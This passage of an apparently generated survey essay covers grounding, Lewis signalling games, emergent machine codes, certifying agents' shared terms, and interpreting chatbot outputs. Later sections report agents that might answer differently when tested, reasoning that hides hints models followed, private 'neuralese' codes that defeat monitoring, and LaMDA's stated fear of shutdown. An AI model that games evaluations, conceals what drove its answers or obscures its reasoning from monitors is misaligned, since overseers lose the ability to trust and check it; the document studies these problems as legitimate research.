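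Human-AI pairs solved more puzzles when the describer could see the board, as human pairs had in earlier experiments, but they didn't improve from one puzzle to the next. When the describer couldn't see the board, human pairs in the earlier work had talked more to compensate, whereas the human-AI pairs asked and corrected less. When one person asked "is that right?", GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see her progress and went on to the next tile. In another session, someone told it to rotate a cream tile and had to tell it again on the next puzzle. It also kept using full descriptions such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern", while people shortened theirs. The people did most of the adapting, and some adopted the model's tile numbers.

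The study had no human pairs of its own, and the pairs in earlier studies mostly talked aloud, so some of the differences may come from typing. GPT-4.1 is also well behind the models of late 2026. The results are best read as a record of how one model failed, and repeating the test could show whether newer models still fail.

### Remembering what both sides agreed

An assistant that works for someone over months has to preserve the common ground between conversations. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, tested this in October with 160 scenarios. In one scenario, the assistant offers to decline future sales pitches without asking. The user accepts the offer in one version and changes the subject in the other. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first version and ask the user in the second. It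 got credit only if it handled both versions correctly.

Across four small, fast models and several memory systems, the best score was 23 per cent. An assistant that tossed a coin to decide whether to act or ask would score about 25 per cent. Even with the complete history, the models' best score was 14 per cent. Some memory systems lost the information about acceptance when they saved or searched their notes, but models given the full history mostly failed to use the evidence in it.

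Two complete assistants, Hermes and OpenJarvis, made a more worrying mistake. They recorded 86 to 100 per cent of the ignored proposals they kept in memory as confirmed information or facts about the user. In Stalnaker's terms, it was common ground that the assistant had made a proposal, but the assistants stored it as though the user had accepted it. A user who later read "declines sales pitches automatically" in her profile might not know that the idea came from the assistant.

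Labelling each proposal as accepted or not helped a great deal: one DeepSeek model reached 43 per cent with the labels, and 73 per cent when it could also reason before acting. Chen and colleagues also built a separate ledger that the assistant must check before it acts. It records who proposed an arrangement, whether the other side accepted it and where it applies. When the same model had the full history, adding the ledger raised its score from 6 to 56 per cent. They did not test the largest models, which may do better without a ledger.

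Real conversations are less clear than these scenarios. Chen and colleagues found that in logged conversations, users ignored about 24 per cent of assistants' proposals and accepted about 41 per cent only implicitly, and the agents they tested treated the two alike. Clark and Brennan's theory doesn't fully separate them either. A user who moves on to a sensible next question gives evidence that she understood the proposal, but she may not have agreed to it. An assistant that will act on someone's behalf needs evidence of both understanding and agreement.

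### What agreement can do for reference

Conversation works well for choosing among things that both sides can already represent. The two sides can establish that "it" means the budget review, or settle how to use a new name such as "Orvane". But, as Coelho Mollo and Millière argued, conversation can't supply the original connection to the world. Two text-only chatbots could agree on the date, agenda and guest list of a budget review at a company that doesn't exist. Stalnaker's definition allows for this because people can jointly take something false for granted, in which case the context set excludes the actual situation.

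Speakers can also agree on an instruction while understanding it differently, because they stop checking once they understand each other well enough for the task. A user and an assistant may both accept "move the review" when the user expects the room booking to move too and the assistant would change only the calendar entry. The difference will go unnoticed until somebody needs the room.

A shared object makes such differences easier to find, as the view of the board did in the puzzles. If the assistant says "Done" and the user opens her calendar and sees the dentist appointment on Friday, she knows that the assistant took "it" to mean something else, even if the conversation went smoothly.

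## Can artificial agents build a shared language, and can others verify it?

When an assistant moves the wrong appointment, its user can see the mistake in the calendar. When two artificial agents work together, nobody may be watching, and the agents may use ordinary words differently from each other or invent their own signals. Research on how such signals arise predates language models and began with simple players that do almost no reasoning.

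### How a signal acquires a meaning

In 1969 David Lewis described a game in which two players without a common language can develop one. In its smallest version, the world is in state 1 or state 2, with equal probability. A sender sees the state and sends signal A or signal B. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses act 1 or act 2. Both players win if the act matches the state. They can always win by using A for state 1 and B for state 2, or the reverse, and nothing about the signals favours either code.

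In *Learning to signal*, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009) studied players who learn this game by drawing balls from urns. The sender has an urn for each state, each starting with one ball marked A and one marked B. The receiver has an urn for each signal, each starting with one ball marked 1 and one marked 2. On every turn, each player draws a ball at random from the relevant urn, acts on its label and puts it back. After a win, each player adds another ball with the same label to that urn. After a loss, nothing changes.

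Suppose the first state is 2, the sender draws A and the receiver draws 2. They win, so the sender's urn for state 2 now holds two A balls and one B ball, and the receiver's urn for A holds one ball marked 1 and two marked 2. The next time the state is 2, their chance of winning is

(2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 11/18

or about 61 per cent. In state 1 it has dropped to 5/12, because A now tends to produce the wrong act. The average of the two is 37/72, slightly better than the half they started with.

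This small advantage tends to grow. Let n₁A be the number of A balls in the sender's urn for state 1, and so on, and consider

Q = n₁A × n₂B − n₁B × n₂A

At the start Q is zero. After the first win it is −1, so the players are more likely to use A for state 2. Argiento and colleagues used the proportions of balls instead of the numbers, and showed that once this quantity leaves zero, further play tends to push it further in the same direction. They proved that, with probability 1, the share of rounds the players win approaches 100 per cent. Each of the two codes emerges half the time.

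So a signal that meant nothing to either player at first can come to carry information about a state and lead to an act that suits that state. On a teleosemantic theory, the signal even has content, because the players keep using it as a result of its past successes. But the game doesn't determine whether signal A means "the state is 2" or "do act 2", since state 2 and act 2 always occur together.

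Larger games fail more often. In *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, Barrett (2006) ran the urn model in runs of a million rounds and counted a run as a failure if the players won less than 80 per cent of the rounds. With three states, three signals and three acts, 9.6 per cent of runs failed. The failure rate was 21.9 per cent with four of each and 59.4 per cent with eight.

In the failed games with three states, the players used two signals for the same state and the remaining signal for both of the others. The receiver then had to guess between those two states, and the pair won about two thirds of the time. They kept this code because neither player could do better by changing alone. Adding two spare signals prevented all such failures in 200 runs. Removing a ball after each loss cut the failure rate with four states from 21.9 to 0.8 per cent. But when one of three states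 came up 80 per cent of the time, none of 100 runs produced a perfect code.

*Reinforcement learning in signaling game* proves that incomplete codes of this kind can become permanent in games of any size. A state can end up with two signals, or a signal with two states, as long as no state with two signals shares either of them with another state. Every pattern that meets this condition has some chance of emerging.

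An observer who sees two agents succeed most of the time therefore can't assume that their signals distinguish all the situations that matter to her, especially if some are rare. Barrett also warns against treating the categories in such a language as natural divisions of the world, though they may look natural. The players have them only because those distinctions brought rewards.

### Robots that named colours

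In the signalling game, someone has already divided the world into states. The roboticist Luc Steels wanted machines to divide the world themselves. *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?* (Steels, 2008) describes a game in which robots with cameras walked up to a table of colour samples. The robots started with no colour categories and no words.

One robot, chosen at random as the speaker, picked a sample and looked for a category that fitted it and none of the others. If it had no such category, it created one around that colour. If it had no word for the category, it made up a word, such as "wabado", from random syllables. The hearer pointed to the sample it associated with the word, or guessed, and the speaker showed whether the choice was right. After a success, both robots strengthened the link between the word and the category and weakened competing links. After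 a failure, they weakened the link they had used.

A population of 20 agents, which took turns using the robot bodies, succeeded in almost all their games. Their categories also grew more alike, because the agents adjusted them after each game. Among agents that only practised telling colours apart, without naming them, categories varied much more from agent to agent. This supports the earlier suggestion that some shared concepts come from communication.

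Steels compared his robots with Shakey, a robot of the early 1970s that could obey a command to approach a pyramid in the next room. Shakey's programmers had worked out which objects the word "pyramid" should refer to and written this into the machine. Later robots learned to link words to objects from examples, but people still supplied the words and chose the examples. Steels's colour-naming robots invented both the words and the categories and tested these on objects in front of them, so he concluded that their symbols had a meaning of their own.

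*Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* objects that the programmers decided what counted as success, so the standard still came from outside the robots. It adds that a model of communication needn't contain meaning, just as a model of lactation produces no milk. This comparison is weak, because the robots' words did direct other robots to coloured samples. The objection about success is fair, but it would also apply to animals, since evolution set the standards their internal states have to meet.

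Taddeo and Floridi, in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, had proposed a stricter test, the "zero semantical commitment condition", under which a solution may not build any meaning into the agent or supply it from outside. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* argues that no solution could meet this condition, because without some goal there is no difference between using a symbol correctly and using it wrongly. It grants that Steels has an answer to the "easy" problem of reproducing what meaning does, but says he leaves the "hard" problem untouched. That problem involves conscious experience, which is a separate question.

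Harnad, who first posed the grounding problem, raised a more damaging objection. In *Language and the game of life* (2005), a commentary on an earlier account of the colour experiments, he argued that colours are unusual categories and that language is more than naming. In his view, language evolved because it lets one creature give another a new category by instruction, as in his zebra example. The robots in the colour game could agree on names only for samples they could both see, so neither could teach the other about a colour that wasn't shown.

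### Networks that invented their own codes

From about 2017, researchers repeated these games with neural networks, which could handle photographs. Angeliki Lazaridou, Alexander Peysakhovich and Marco Baroni showed two pictures to a pair of networks and told one of the networks which was the target. That network sent a single symbol, and the other had to choose the target. The networks learned to do this well.

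In 2018 Diane Bouchacourt and Baroni found that networks trained on photographs could also play the game with images of random noise, so their symbols need not have stood for the things in the pictures. The two networks represented images in nearly the same way, but these representations didn't capture what kinds of object the images showed. The networks won by using some low-level difference between the two pictures. An observer who watched only the games with photographs might have translated a symbol as "dog" as confidently as Quine's linguist wrote down "Rabbit".

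Other codes had no reusable parts. In 2017 Satwik Kottur and colleagues trained networks to exchange information about objects that differed in shape, colour and style. With enough symbols available, the networks gave each object its own code, so the code for a red square might share nothing with the code for a red circle. Separate symbols for colour and shape appeared only when the researchers restricted the vocabulary and one network's memory. Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues found in 2020 that networks could sometimes describe new combinations even when their codes had no obvious parts. Such a code may work well for the networks, but an observer can't learn it one part at a time.

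Jacob Andreas, Anca Dragan and Dan Klein tried to translate these codes in 2017. They matched a network's message with an English phrase if both would lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. In 2025, Itay Levy and colleagues tried to translate such codes into English without paired examples. In *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026), Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues judge that such translation remains unreliable.

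Language models already share a language with each other and with us, so they rarely need to build one from nothing, but they can still form new conventions. In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had populations of language models play a naming game in pairs. Each model chose a name from a short list, gained points if its partner had chosen the same one, and could see only its own recent rounds. Whole populations settled on one name without any central instruction. Sometimes a population favoured particular names even though its members had no preference when tested alone, so an observer could not have predicted the group's choice by examining one model. A small minority committed to a different name could also overturn an established one.

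Also in 2025, Tom Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave language models artificial languages whose words had no internal structure. As the models used the languages with each other, the words became more systematic and easier to learn. But passing a language from one set of models to the next could also produce a degenerate vocabulary, in which one word had several meanings, much as in Barrett's failed games.

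The meanings of existing words can also drift. Schoenegger and colleagues point out that two agents built on the same language model may come to use a term differently because of further training, different standing instructions or separate updates. Rewards for completing a task may also lead agents to develop private codes, and even models working alone have given ordinary words unusual meanings in their own reasoning.

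### A shared goal instead of a dictionary

An agent that takes part in a conversation can check its interpretation by seeing whether the conversation gets it what it wants, which an outside translator cannot do. In *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, Juba and Sudan (2007) asked how much this check could achieve if the two sides had no common language. They imagined an extraterrestrial, Alice, contacting Bob on Earth by radio.

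Juba and Sudan accept from the start that some misunderstandings would never be noticed. If Alice and Bob consistently swapped "left" with "right" and "clockwise" with "counter-clockwise", as in the earlier swap of Paris and Rome, their conversation could make perfect sense to both of them. Juba and Sudan count such a conversation as a success. They ask only whether Bob can achieve his purpose, which is to get the answer to a yes-or-no question too hard for him to work out alone.

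Bob tries every possible way of interpreting Alice, one after another. Under each interpretation, he asks her for the answer and then cross-examines her about it. Computer scientists had already designed ways of questioning that almost always catch a false answer, even when the person answering has far more computing power than the questioner. Bob accepts the first answer that survives. The method works for PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Outside that class, Bob can't check the answers, and any method he uses will fail with some helpful version of Alice.

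Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, extended the result from hard questions to goals in general. In their example, a computer has to print a page without knowing which format the printer accepts. It can try each format and see what comes out. This requires what they call sensing, which means that the computer must eventually notice when it is making no progress and must get no false alarms when it is using a suitable format. They prove that a user with sensing, such as the computer, can achieve the goal with any printer, or any other helper, that some user of this kind could have used successfully.

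The number of failures depends on how far down the list the right interpretation comes, and the list grows exponentially with the length of the instructions needed to interpret the other agent. Juba and Sudan show that such a long search is unavoidable in general by imagining an Alice who ignores every message that doesn't begin with a secret password. If the password has k binary digits, there are 2ᵏ possibilities, which is about a million for 20 digits and about a trillion for 40. Bob can't narrow these down, because Alice doesn't respond to any wrong password.

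Goldreich and colleagues don't recommend building such a system. In practice, they advise putting the most likely interpretations first, so that a user with roughly correct expectations has almost no overhead. The customer and the bartender started from such a list, and they would have noticed any mistake when the drink arrived.

Whether Bob would then understand Alice depends on what understanding requires. Juba and Sudan say that his success doesn't show he has learned her language. Goldreich and colleagues associate the meaning of communication with the goal it achieves, and cite Wittgenstein's builder, who calls "slab!" and gets a slab. That standard works for a printer, but it is much less useful when the goal is hard to check. If an agent reports that it has deleted every copy of a file, its user's screen may look the same whether or not it has, and she can't learn from feedback what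 the agent meant by "every copy".

### When both sides try to learn

Bob could find the right interpretation because Alice was not changing her language to suit him. *Universal Communication via Robust Coordination* (Leshno and Sudan, 2013) examines what happens when neither player has agreed to keep a fixed strategy. In its example, Alice and Bob are on a game show. Each round, Alice sees which of two curtains hides a prize and signals this to Bob by choosing the order in which he sees two pictures. Bob then picks a curtain, and both learn whether they have won. The pictures are new every time, so a win doesn't establish which order means "left" in the next round.

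Bob can learn any fixed rule that Alice follows, however complicated, if it is on his list of rules she might be using and it gives him another chance after any mistake. He acts on the first rule on the list that fits what she has done so far, and abandons it once he has failed more often than it would allow. If Alice stopped cooperating for good after one wrong password, a correct guess later would not help.

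Suppose instead that Alice and Bob both run the same learning program, which never acts at random, and that the option labelled 0 in Alice's copy is labelled 1 in Bob's. In the first round both choose 0, so they choose different codes and lose. Their records now mirror each other, so in the next round they again pick the same label and therefore different codes, and they lose every round this way. Because the labels are arbitrary, neither player can rule out this situation in advance. Leshno and Sudan prove that no deterministic method can guarantee success for two players in such symmetric positions.

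Two players can break the symmetry between them if each privately tosses a coin to decide whether to stick to a fixed choice or try to learn the other's. Half the time they take different roles, and one can then learn from the other. If they keep losing, they toss again. Steels's robots broke the symmetry in a similar way, since one of them became the speaker at random in each game. Most language models also choose their words partly at random, so two copies of the same model need not keep making the same choices.

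### Certifying words one at a time

These theories concern how agents come to coordinate, but a company that already runs many agents needs to know whether its agents do. Schoenegger and colleagues give the example of one agent that sets policy and tells another to "flag high-risk cases". If the first counts any concern as high-risk and the second counts only severe ones, the second will miss cases that the first wanted flagged, while both appear to apply the same policy.

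Their protocol tests for such differences with a version of Quine's stimulus meaning, the situations that prompt a speaker's assent or dissent. Two agents receive the same events, such as pictures, transactions or social media posts. For each event and each term, an agent says that the term applies, that it doesn't, or that it has no verdict. A public ledger records the answers. Two agents contradict each other if one says that a term applies to an event and the other says that it doesn't. The protocol doesn't limit how much the agents' internal representations can differ.

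A sample might make two agents look more alike than they are, so the protocol calculates an upper limit on their true rate of contradiction. Let k be the number of events on which both agents gave a definite verdict, and p the share of those on which they contradicted each other. The limit is

u = [p + z²/2k + z√(p(1 − p)/k + z²/4k²)] / (1 + z²/k)

where z is 1.645 for 95 per cent confidence. If the agents contradict each other once in 100 events, then

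u = (0.0100 + 0.0135 + 0.0212) / 1.0271

or about 4.4 per cent. If the highest acceptable rate is 5 per cent, the term passes. With three contradictions in 100, u is about 7.3 per cent, so the term fails even though the agents agreed on 97 events. Two contradictions give 5.9 per cent, which also fails. Even without any contradictions, a term needs at least 52 events to pass.

Terms that pass form a certified core, and the agents use only these for decisions that require agreement. They can use other words for less important purposes. The protocol retests the core periodically and removes any term whose use has drifted. To restore a term, the agent with fewer definite verdicts on it can adopt the other agent's usage, and both then take a new test.

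Schoenegger and colleagues first tried this on simulated agents with six colour terms. A little random noise changed some verdicts in every condition.

| How the agents differed | Contradictions with all six terms | Contradictions with certified terms | Average number of terms certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| Different use of some terms | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| Random, unrelated use | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

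The last row shows the largest drop in contradictions, mainly because the agents stopped using the words. The protocol certified no terms in 95 of that row's 100 runs, which was correct because those agents had no common vocabulary. In the first row, even agents with identical rules lost about two of their six terms to noise and small samples.

The researchers then trained two versions of a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to moderate online content in different ways. The vocabulary was "harmful", "misleading", "sensitive", "spam", "benign" and "escalate". With the limit at 6 per cent, only "benign" and "sensitive" passed. Contradictions fell from 5.3 per cent with all six terms to 2.6 per cent with these two. The test used 50 new events, so the lower figure for two terms can represent only a couple of contradictions. The agents also lost "harmful" and "escalate", which a moderation team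 could hardly do without. The protocol did identify the problem terms, which may be more useful than the smaller vocabulary.

### What a certificate leaves open

The 95 per cent guarantee is approximate. If the agents' true rate of contradiction on a term is just above 5 per cent, the term has about a 7 per cent chance of passing 52 events without a contradiction (0.95⁵² is 0.069), which is more than the promised 5 per cent. The guarantee also applies to each term separately. If a decision depends on ten certified terms, each with a contradiction rate of 5 per cent, the agents could contradict each other on at least one of them in up to half of all cases.

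The rule about missing verdicts is a bigger weakness. In the simulations, a term could pass even if both agents gave a definite verdict on only 10 per cent of the events where at least one did. One agent might call 1,000 cases high-risk while the other gave no definite verdict on 900 of them. If they agreed on the remaining 100, "high-risk" would pass, although the second agent might flag only a tenth of the cases the first would.

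The protocol assumes that agents give the same verdicts in a test as they would at work. Schoenegger and colleagues think that cheating would take several steps of planning, and that this is likely beyond current systems. This seems too confident. When models were being tested, the text produced by the natural language autoencoders described earlier often mentioned evaluations, even when the models themselves didn't. An agent could also spoil a certificate without planning to, by applying "sensitive" more cautiously to posts that look like test material. The random test times and hidden events that the researchers suggest would reduce both problems.

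Agreement on a sample also doesn't determine what a word means. The calculation covers only events like those in the test, so two agents could agree on a hundred English posts and disagree about the first one in Turkish. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that agents might agree on "high" and on "risk" but not on "high-risk". And if one agent used a word for rabbits and another used it for stages of rabbits, they would never contradict each other.

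Two agents can also agree because they make the same mistake. If both learned to call any post with a web link "spam", the term could pass the test with no contradictions. An outsider could spot this in the ledger, which shows which posts the agents judged and how. She could also take part herself, because the protocol's definitions don't require both agents to be machines. She would need to give at least 52 verdicts for each word and repeat the test after every update, but she would learn how often the agent's use of "harmful" contradicted her own.

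## How should a language model's outputs be read?

A company can test its agents on hundreds of posts to see how they use the word "harmful". But someone talking to a chatbot usually has only the reply on the screen, and has to decide how much of it to take at face value.

Suppose a customer asks a phone company's chatbot which of two contracts costs less over two years. Plan A costs £20 a month, and Plan B costs £17 a month plus a £60 joining fee. The chatbot writes out some working, which the customer can read, and then replies, "Plan B is cheaper. I'm confident about this, and I'm glad I could help." A good reason to believe the answer may not be a good reason to believe the working, or the remarks about being confident and glad.

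### What an answer means and what produced it

In English, "Plan B is cheaper" means that Plan B costs less, whatever produced the sentence. Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot can mean anything by the sentence, but even those who deny that it can expect the customer to read it as English. The sentence is true because Plan A costs £480 and Plan B costs £468.

The model's answer doesn't reveal what the model represented. Its activations may have tracked the two totals, or only the fact that £17 is less than £20. In the second case, the model would have given the same answer if the joining fee had been £100.

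The company may also have instructed the chatbot to play Max, a salesman who recommends Plan B to everyone. The model would then write "Plan B is cheaper" as Max's line, whatever its activations represented about the prices. When an actor says "I killed him", his words have their ordinary meaning, but the audience doesn't take them as a confession because it knows it is watching a play. The customer can't see the chatbot's instructions, so he may not know that Max is a role.

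A sentence can also suggest more than it literally means. "Some of your calls are free" suggests that others are not, although it would be literally true if all of them were. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) tested how 40 open models read "some" and "or", with and without written reasoning first. Reasoning made the reading significantly more literal in 30 models and less literal in four. In one small model, Qwen3-8B, it made the everyday reading of "some" about 38 percentage points less common. These experiments tested how models read, so they apply most directly to how a chatbot interprets a customer's message. If models also write this literally, a customer could conclude that some calls cost money when none do.

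Even a plain statement from a language model can be hard to understand. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, found that leading models overuse constructions known to slow readers down, such as rare word sequences and nouns turned into verbs, compared with paraphrases of the same text. The effect was smaller in essays. They suggest that developers increasingly optimise models for mathematics, code and reasoning, which reward dense text, and less for successful communication (quoted in Physics arXiv Blog, 2026, *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why*).

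### When an answer counts as testimony

People learn much of what they know from others and check little of it. The philosopher Edward Craig held that a good informant must be competent and must also give listeners some sign of when to rely on her. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) applies this standard to AI without assuming that a model has beliefs or intentions. It adds that a trustworthy source responds to the needs of the people who depend on it.

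A chatbot that got 95 out of 100 contract questions right would still fall short if it sounded just as sure about the five it got wrong. Max falls short even when he is right, because he would recommend Plan B to a customer who would lose money on it.

The customer can therefore treat "Plan B is cheaper" as testimony if the chatbot has a good record on such sums, tends to express doubt where it makes mistakes, and has no instructions to favour a plan. The chatbot can meet these conditions without believing anything. But customers can't tell from the reply whether it meets them, and they rarely have the information to check, so in this case it is easier to do the sum themselves.

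### Why written reasoning can depart from ordinary English

A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before producing each token. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, to the notes people jot down while solving a hard maths problem. The model writes an intermediate result, then uses it as input for the next step.

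Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, point out that developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers. The model attempts a problem several times, and training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely. Suppose a model writes "shine" where a person would write "carry the one", and its later steps treat "shine" as having that meaning. The final answer is correct, so training reinforces "shine" just as it would have reinforced the ordinary phrase.

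A model that writes notes for itself is like both players in Lewis's signalling game, who can win with any code they both follow. Unlike those players, it starts with a strong tendency to use English words as people do. Researchers disagree about how far training weakens that tendency.

The blog post *the unintelligibility is ours* argues that most of the strange text is human shorthand. It examines the reasoning of DeepSeek V3.2, which becomes terser as it goes on, drops verbs and shortens "Dog" to "Dg". The shorthand doesn't save space, as a code invented for that purpose would. The model's software represents "Dg" as two tokens and "Dog" as one, and a passage that took 92 tokens in shorthand took 89 with the words written out in full. The model also sometimes slipped into Chinese, with a spelling mistake that people make when they type Chinese by sound, which we would not expect in a language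 the model had invented.

Some replies to the post cite OpenAI's o3, which wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". One person who had studied o3 reported that its words took on new meanings during capability training, and that later safety training made the repetition worse. Others replied that no other company's models write anything so odd. The DeepSeek evidence can't show what happens when a model is rewarded only for correct answers, because DeepSeek also rewarded its model for keeping to one language.

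An ordinary word can have a private sense for a model even outside its reasoning. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught Google's small model Gemma a made-up word for single-sentence answers, then asked it for synonyms, one of which was "lack". When they added "Give me a lack answer" to their questions, Gemma's average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and a larger Google model also gave much shorter replies. The researchers had changed nothing in Gemma except to add the new word, so "lack" must already have worked as a request for brevity.

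### Can anyone follow the reasoning?

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade five models' reasoning for legibility (whether a person could follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contained every step needed to reach the answer). All five scored above 97 per cent for legibility and above 95 per cent for coverage.

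The researchers included only correct answers to hard problems. A model may be able to solve an easy problem without its written steps, and a failed attempt may be hard to follow because the reasoning itself is confused. This is a sensible way to test whether successful reasoning is readable, but it leaves out the failures that an inspector might most want to understand.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked 100 people to each rate one of four kinds of reasoning about questions such as which events overlapped in time. DeepSeek-R1's text scored 3.46 out of 5 for how well readers felt they understood it, while short, correct explanations generated by an algorithm scored 4.56. R1's text also took much more mental effort to read. Yet when the researchers trained four smaller models on each kind of text, R1's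 text led to the highest accuracy for three of the four.

Gemini had given the same model, R1, 99 per cent for legibility, but on different problems and by different standards. Emmons and colleagues didn't take marks off for long-windedness or wrong turns, which tire human readers.

Roytburg and colleagues measured whether a weaker model could use another model's reasoning. They collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models on problems in mathematics, science and logic. They gave two small models progressively longer openings of each piece and recorded how often the small models could finish the problem. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12, ranked eleventh on this measure. Gemini had given its reasoning about 97 per cent for coverage, perhaps because a capable grader can fill in steps that a small model can't. The legibility of reasoning therefore depends partly on the reader.

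Developers can train for this kind of legibility. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares standard training with a method that keeps a strong model's reasoning easier for a weaker one to follow. Standard training made the strong model use linking phrases such as "That is" and "This gives" less often than the weaker model, while the new method kept them at about the weaker model's rate.

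### Does the reasoning give the real reasons?

A model's written reasoning can be easy to follow and still leave out what determined the answer. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. To test this, they ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint influenced it, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

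In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open models, with 498 questions, six kinds of hint and 41,832 runs. In the 10,276 cases where the hint changed the answer, acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for a version of DeepSeek V3.2. When the hint was a user's opinion, models acknowledged following it about 54 per cent of the time.

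These rates depend on who decides what counts as an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates almost 13 percentage points apart, which is a large difference but much smaller than the 50-point gap between the best and worst models.

A keyword count also found that about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the influence and suppress it. A simpler explanation is that answers are meant to be short and leave out most of the working. Either way, a customer who reads only the answer is much less likely to find out about the hint.

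When a model mentions a hint, that is better evidence about what influenced its answer than when it doesn't mention one. If it writes "the user thinks it's C, so I'll go with C", this is some reason to think the hint mattered. But if a model mentions only a quarter of the hints it follows, the lack of a mention doesn't show that no hint affected the answer.

Researchers can also alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or put mistakes into it. Šekrst and Geld emphasise that the models' answers often stayed the same, and conclude that those answers hadn't depended on the written steps. But the effect of the alterations varied a great deal from task to task, so this conclusion holds only for some problems.

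Reasoning can influence an answer without the model disclosing it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted made-up reasons into models' reasoning. One was that the model should avoid naming Einstein because "his name has been co-opted by pseudo-scientific groups". According to the paper's title, the insertions shaped the models' answers, but the models would not disclose this. Someone who wants to know why Einstein is missing from an answer would do better to read the original reasoning than to ask the model afterwards.

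Reading a model's written reasoning will help less if models start to do more of their work outside the text. According to Hashim, news in September 2026 that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture raised concerns that the model's reasoning would be harder to monitor. Observers of such a model would have to rely more on tools that translate activations into text.

### Words learned from other people's feelings

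The chatbot also wrote that it was confident and glad. A child learns the word "sore" partly because adults see her fall and, while she feels the pain, tell her that her knee must be sore. A language model learns such words from what people wrote about themselves, and nobody pairs "glad" with a state of the network. Training teaches the model where people use the word, so it can write "I'm glad I could help" where a helpful person would, without having a state that does what gladness does in people.

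DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, warns that researchers invite the same confusion when they describe a model's states as emotions, because there is no agreed theory of emotion. DeVita proposes neutral descriptions instead, so that a state resembling belief, for example, would consist of the information behind an output and a certainty from 0 to 1. This suits "I'm confident" fairly well, because researchers can check that number against the model's record. It doesn't help much with "I'm glad", because the model will go on using the word whatever researchers call its states.

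In 2022, the chatbot LaMDA told a Google engineer that it had a deep fear of being switched off. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, treats such a statement as evidence of what it reports only if "I" refers to the system that produces the sentence and the sentence depends on the state it describes.

Šekrst traced how statements of this kind get into two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo 2. The standard denial that an AI has feelings almost never appeared in the pretraining text, but was common in the example conversations that developers chose for later training. Those conversations taught OLMo to speak as an AI, and training on preferences then suppressed its claims to have feelings. When asked to write its own diary, the finished model described a typical human day, even though it could write about an AI's life. When asked for the diary of a fictional AI, it wrote something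 suited to an AI in 12 of 25 attempts.

Changing the format of the conversation affected the answers more than any rewording of the question. Without the hidden markers that show whose turn it is, the model largely stopped describing itself as an AI and returned to its earlier patterns of response. The trained denials therefore belong to the assistant character, which the format triggers. They are no better as evidence than claims to have feelings, because both come from training that never checked the model's internal states. These models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

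*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) objects that people treat AI systems as informants about facts but dismiss everything they say about their inner states. Some of this difference is justified, because developers can check an answer about phone contracts and reward the model when it is right, but they have had no comparable way to check "I'm glad". This is a reason to withhold belief in the sentence, but not to conclude that it is false.

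### Planting a thought

Researchers can avoid this problem by creating the internal state themselves. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models. He recorded a model's activations in response to a question about a word such as "dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a vector for the concept of dust. He then added the vector to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

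To succeed, the model had to report detecting a planted thought before mentioning the word, and then name the right concept. This rules out cases where the model writes about dust and then infers from its own text that dust was the planted concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials with the best settings. In 100 trials with nothing planted, it never claimed to detect anything.

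The true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 3 per cent, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. Even then, if half of all trials contained a planted thought, at least 87 per cent of the model's positive reports would be right:

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.03) = 0.87

A denial would be worth much less. If the other 80 per cent of planted thoughts all led to denials and there were no false alarms, the share of denials that were wrong would be

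0.80 / (0.80 + 1.00) = 0.44

which is not far from the half that one would expect without asking the model at all.

To check whether the planted vectors made the model more likely to say yes to anything, Lindsey planted them while asking unrelated questions to which the right answer was no. The model did not say yes more often. Its answers were far less reliable when he asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", which is closer to how a curious user would ask. Opus 4.1 said yes to this question 20 per cent of the time with nothing planted and 42 per cent with a planted concept, but it appeared to recognise the concept in only 2 of the 50 replies given with one planted.

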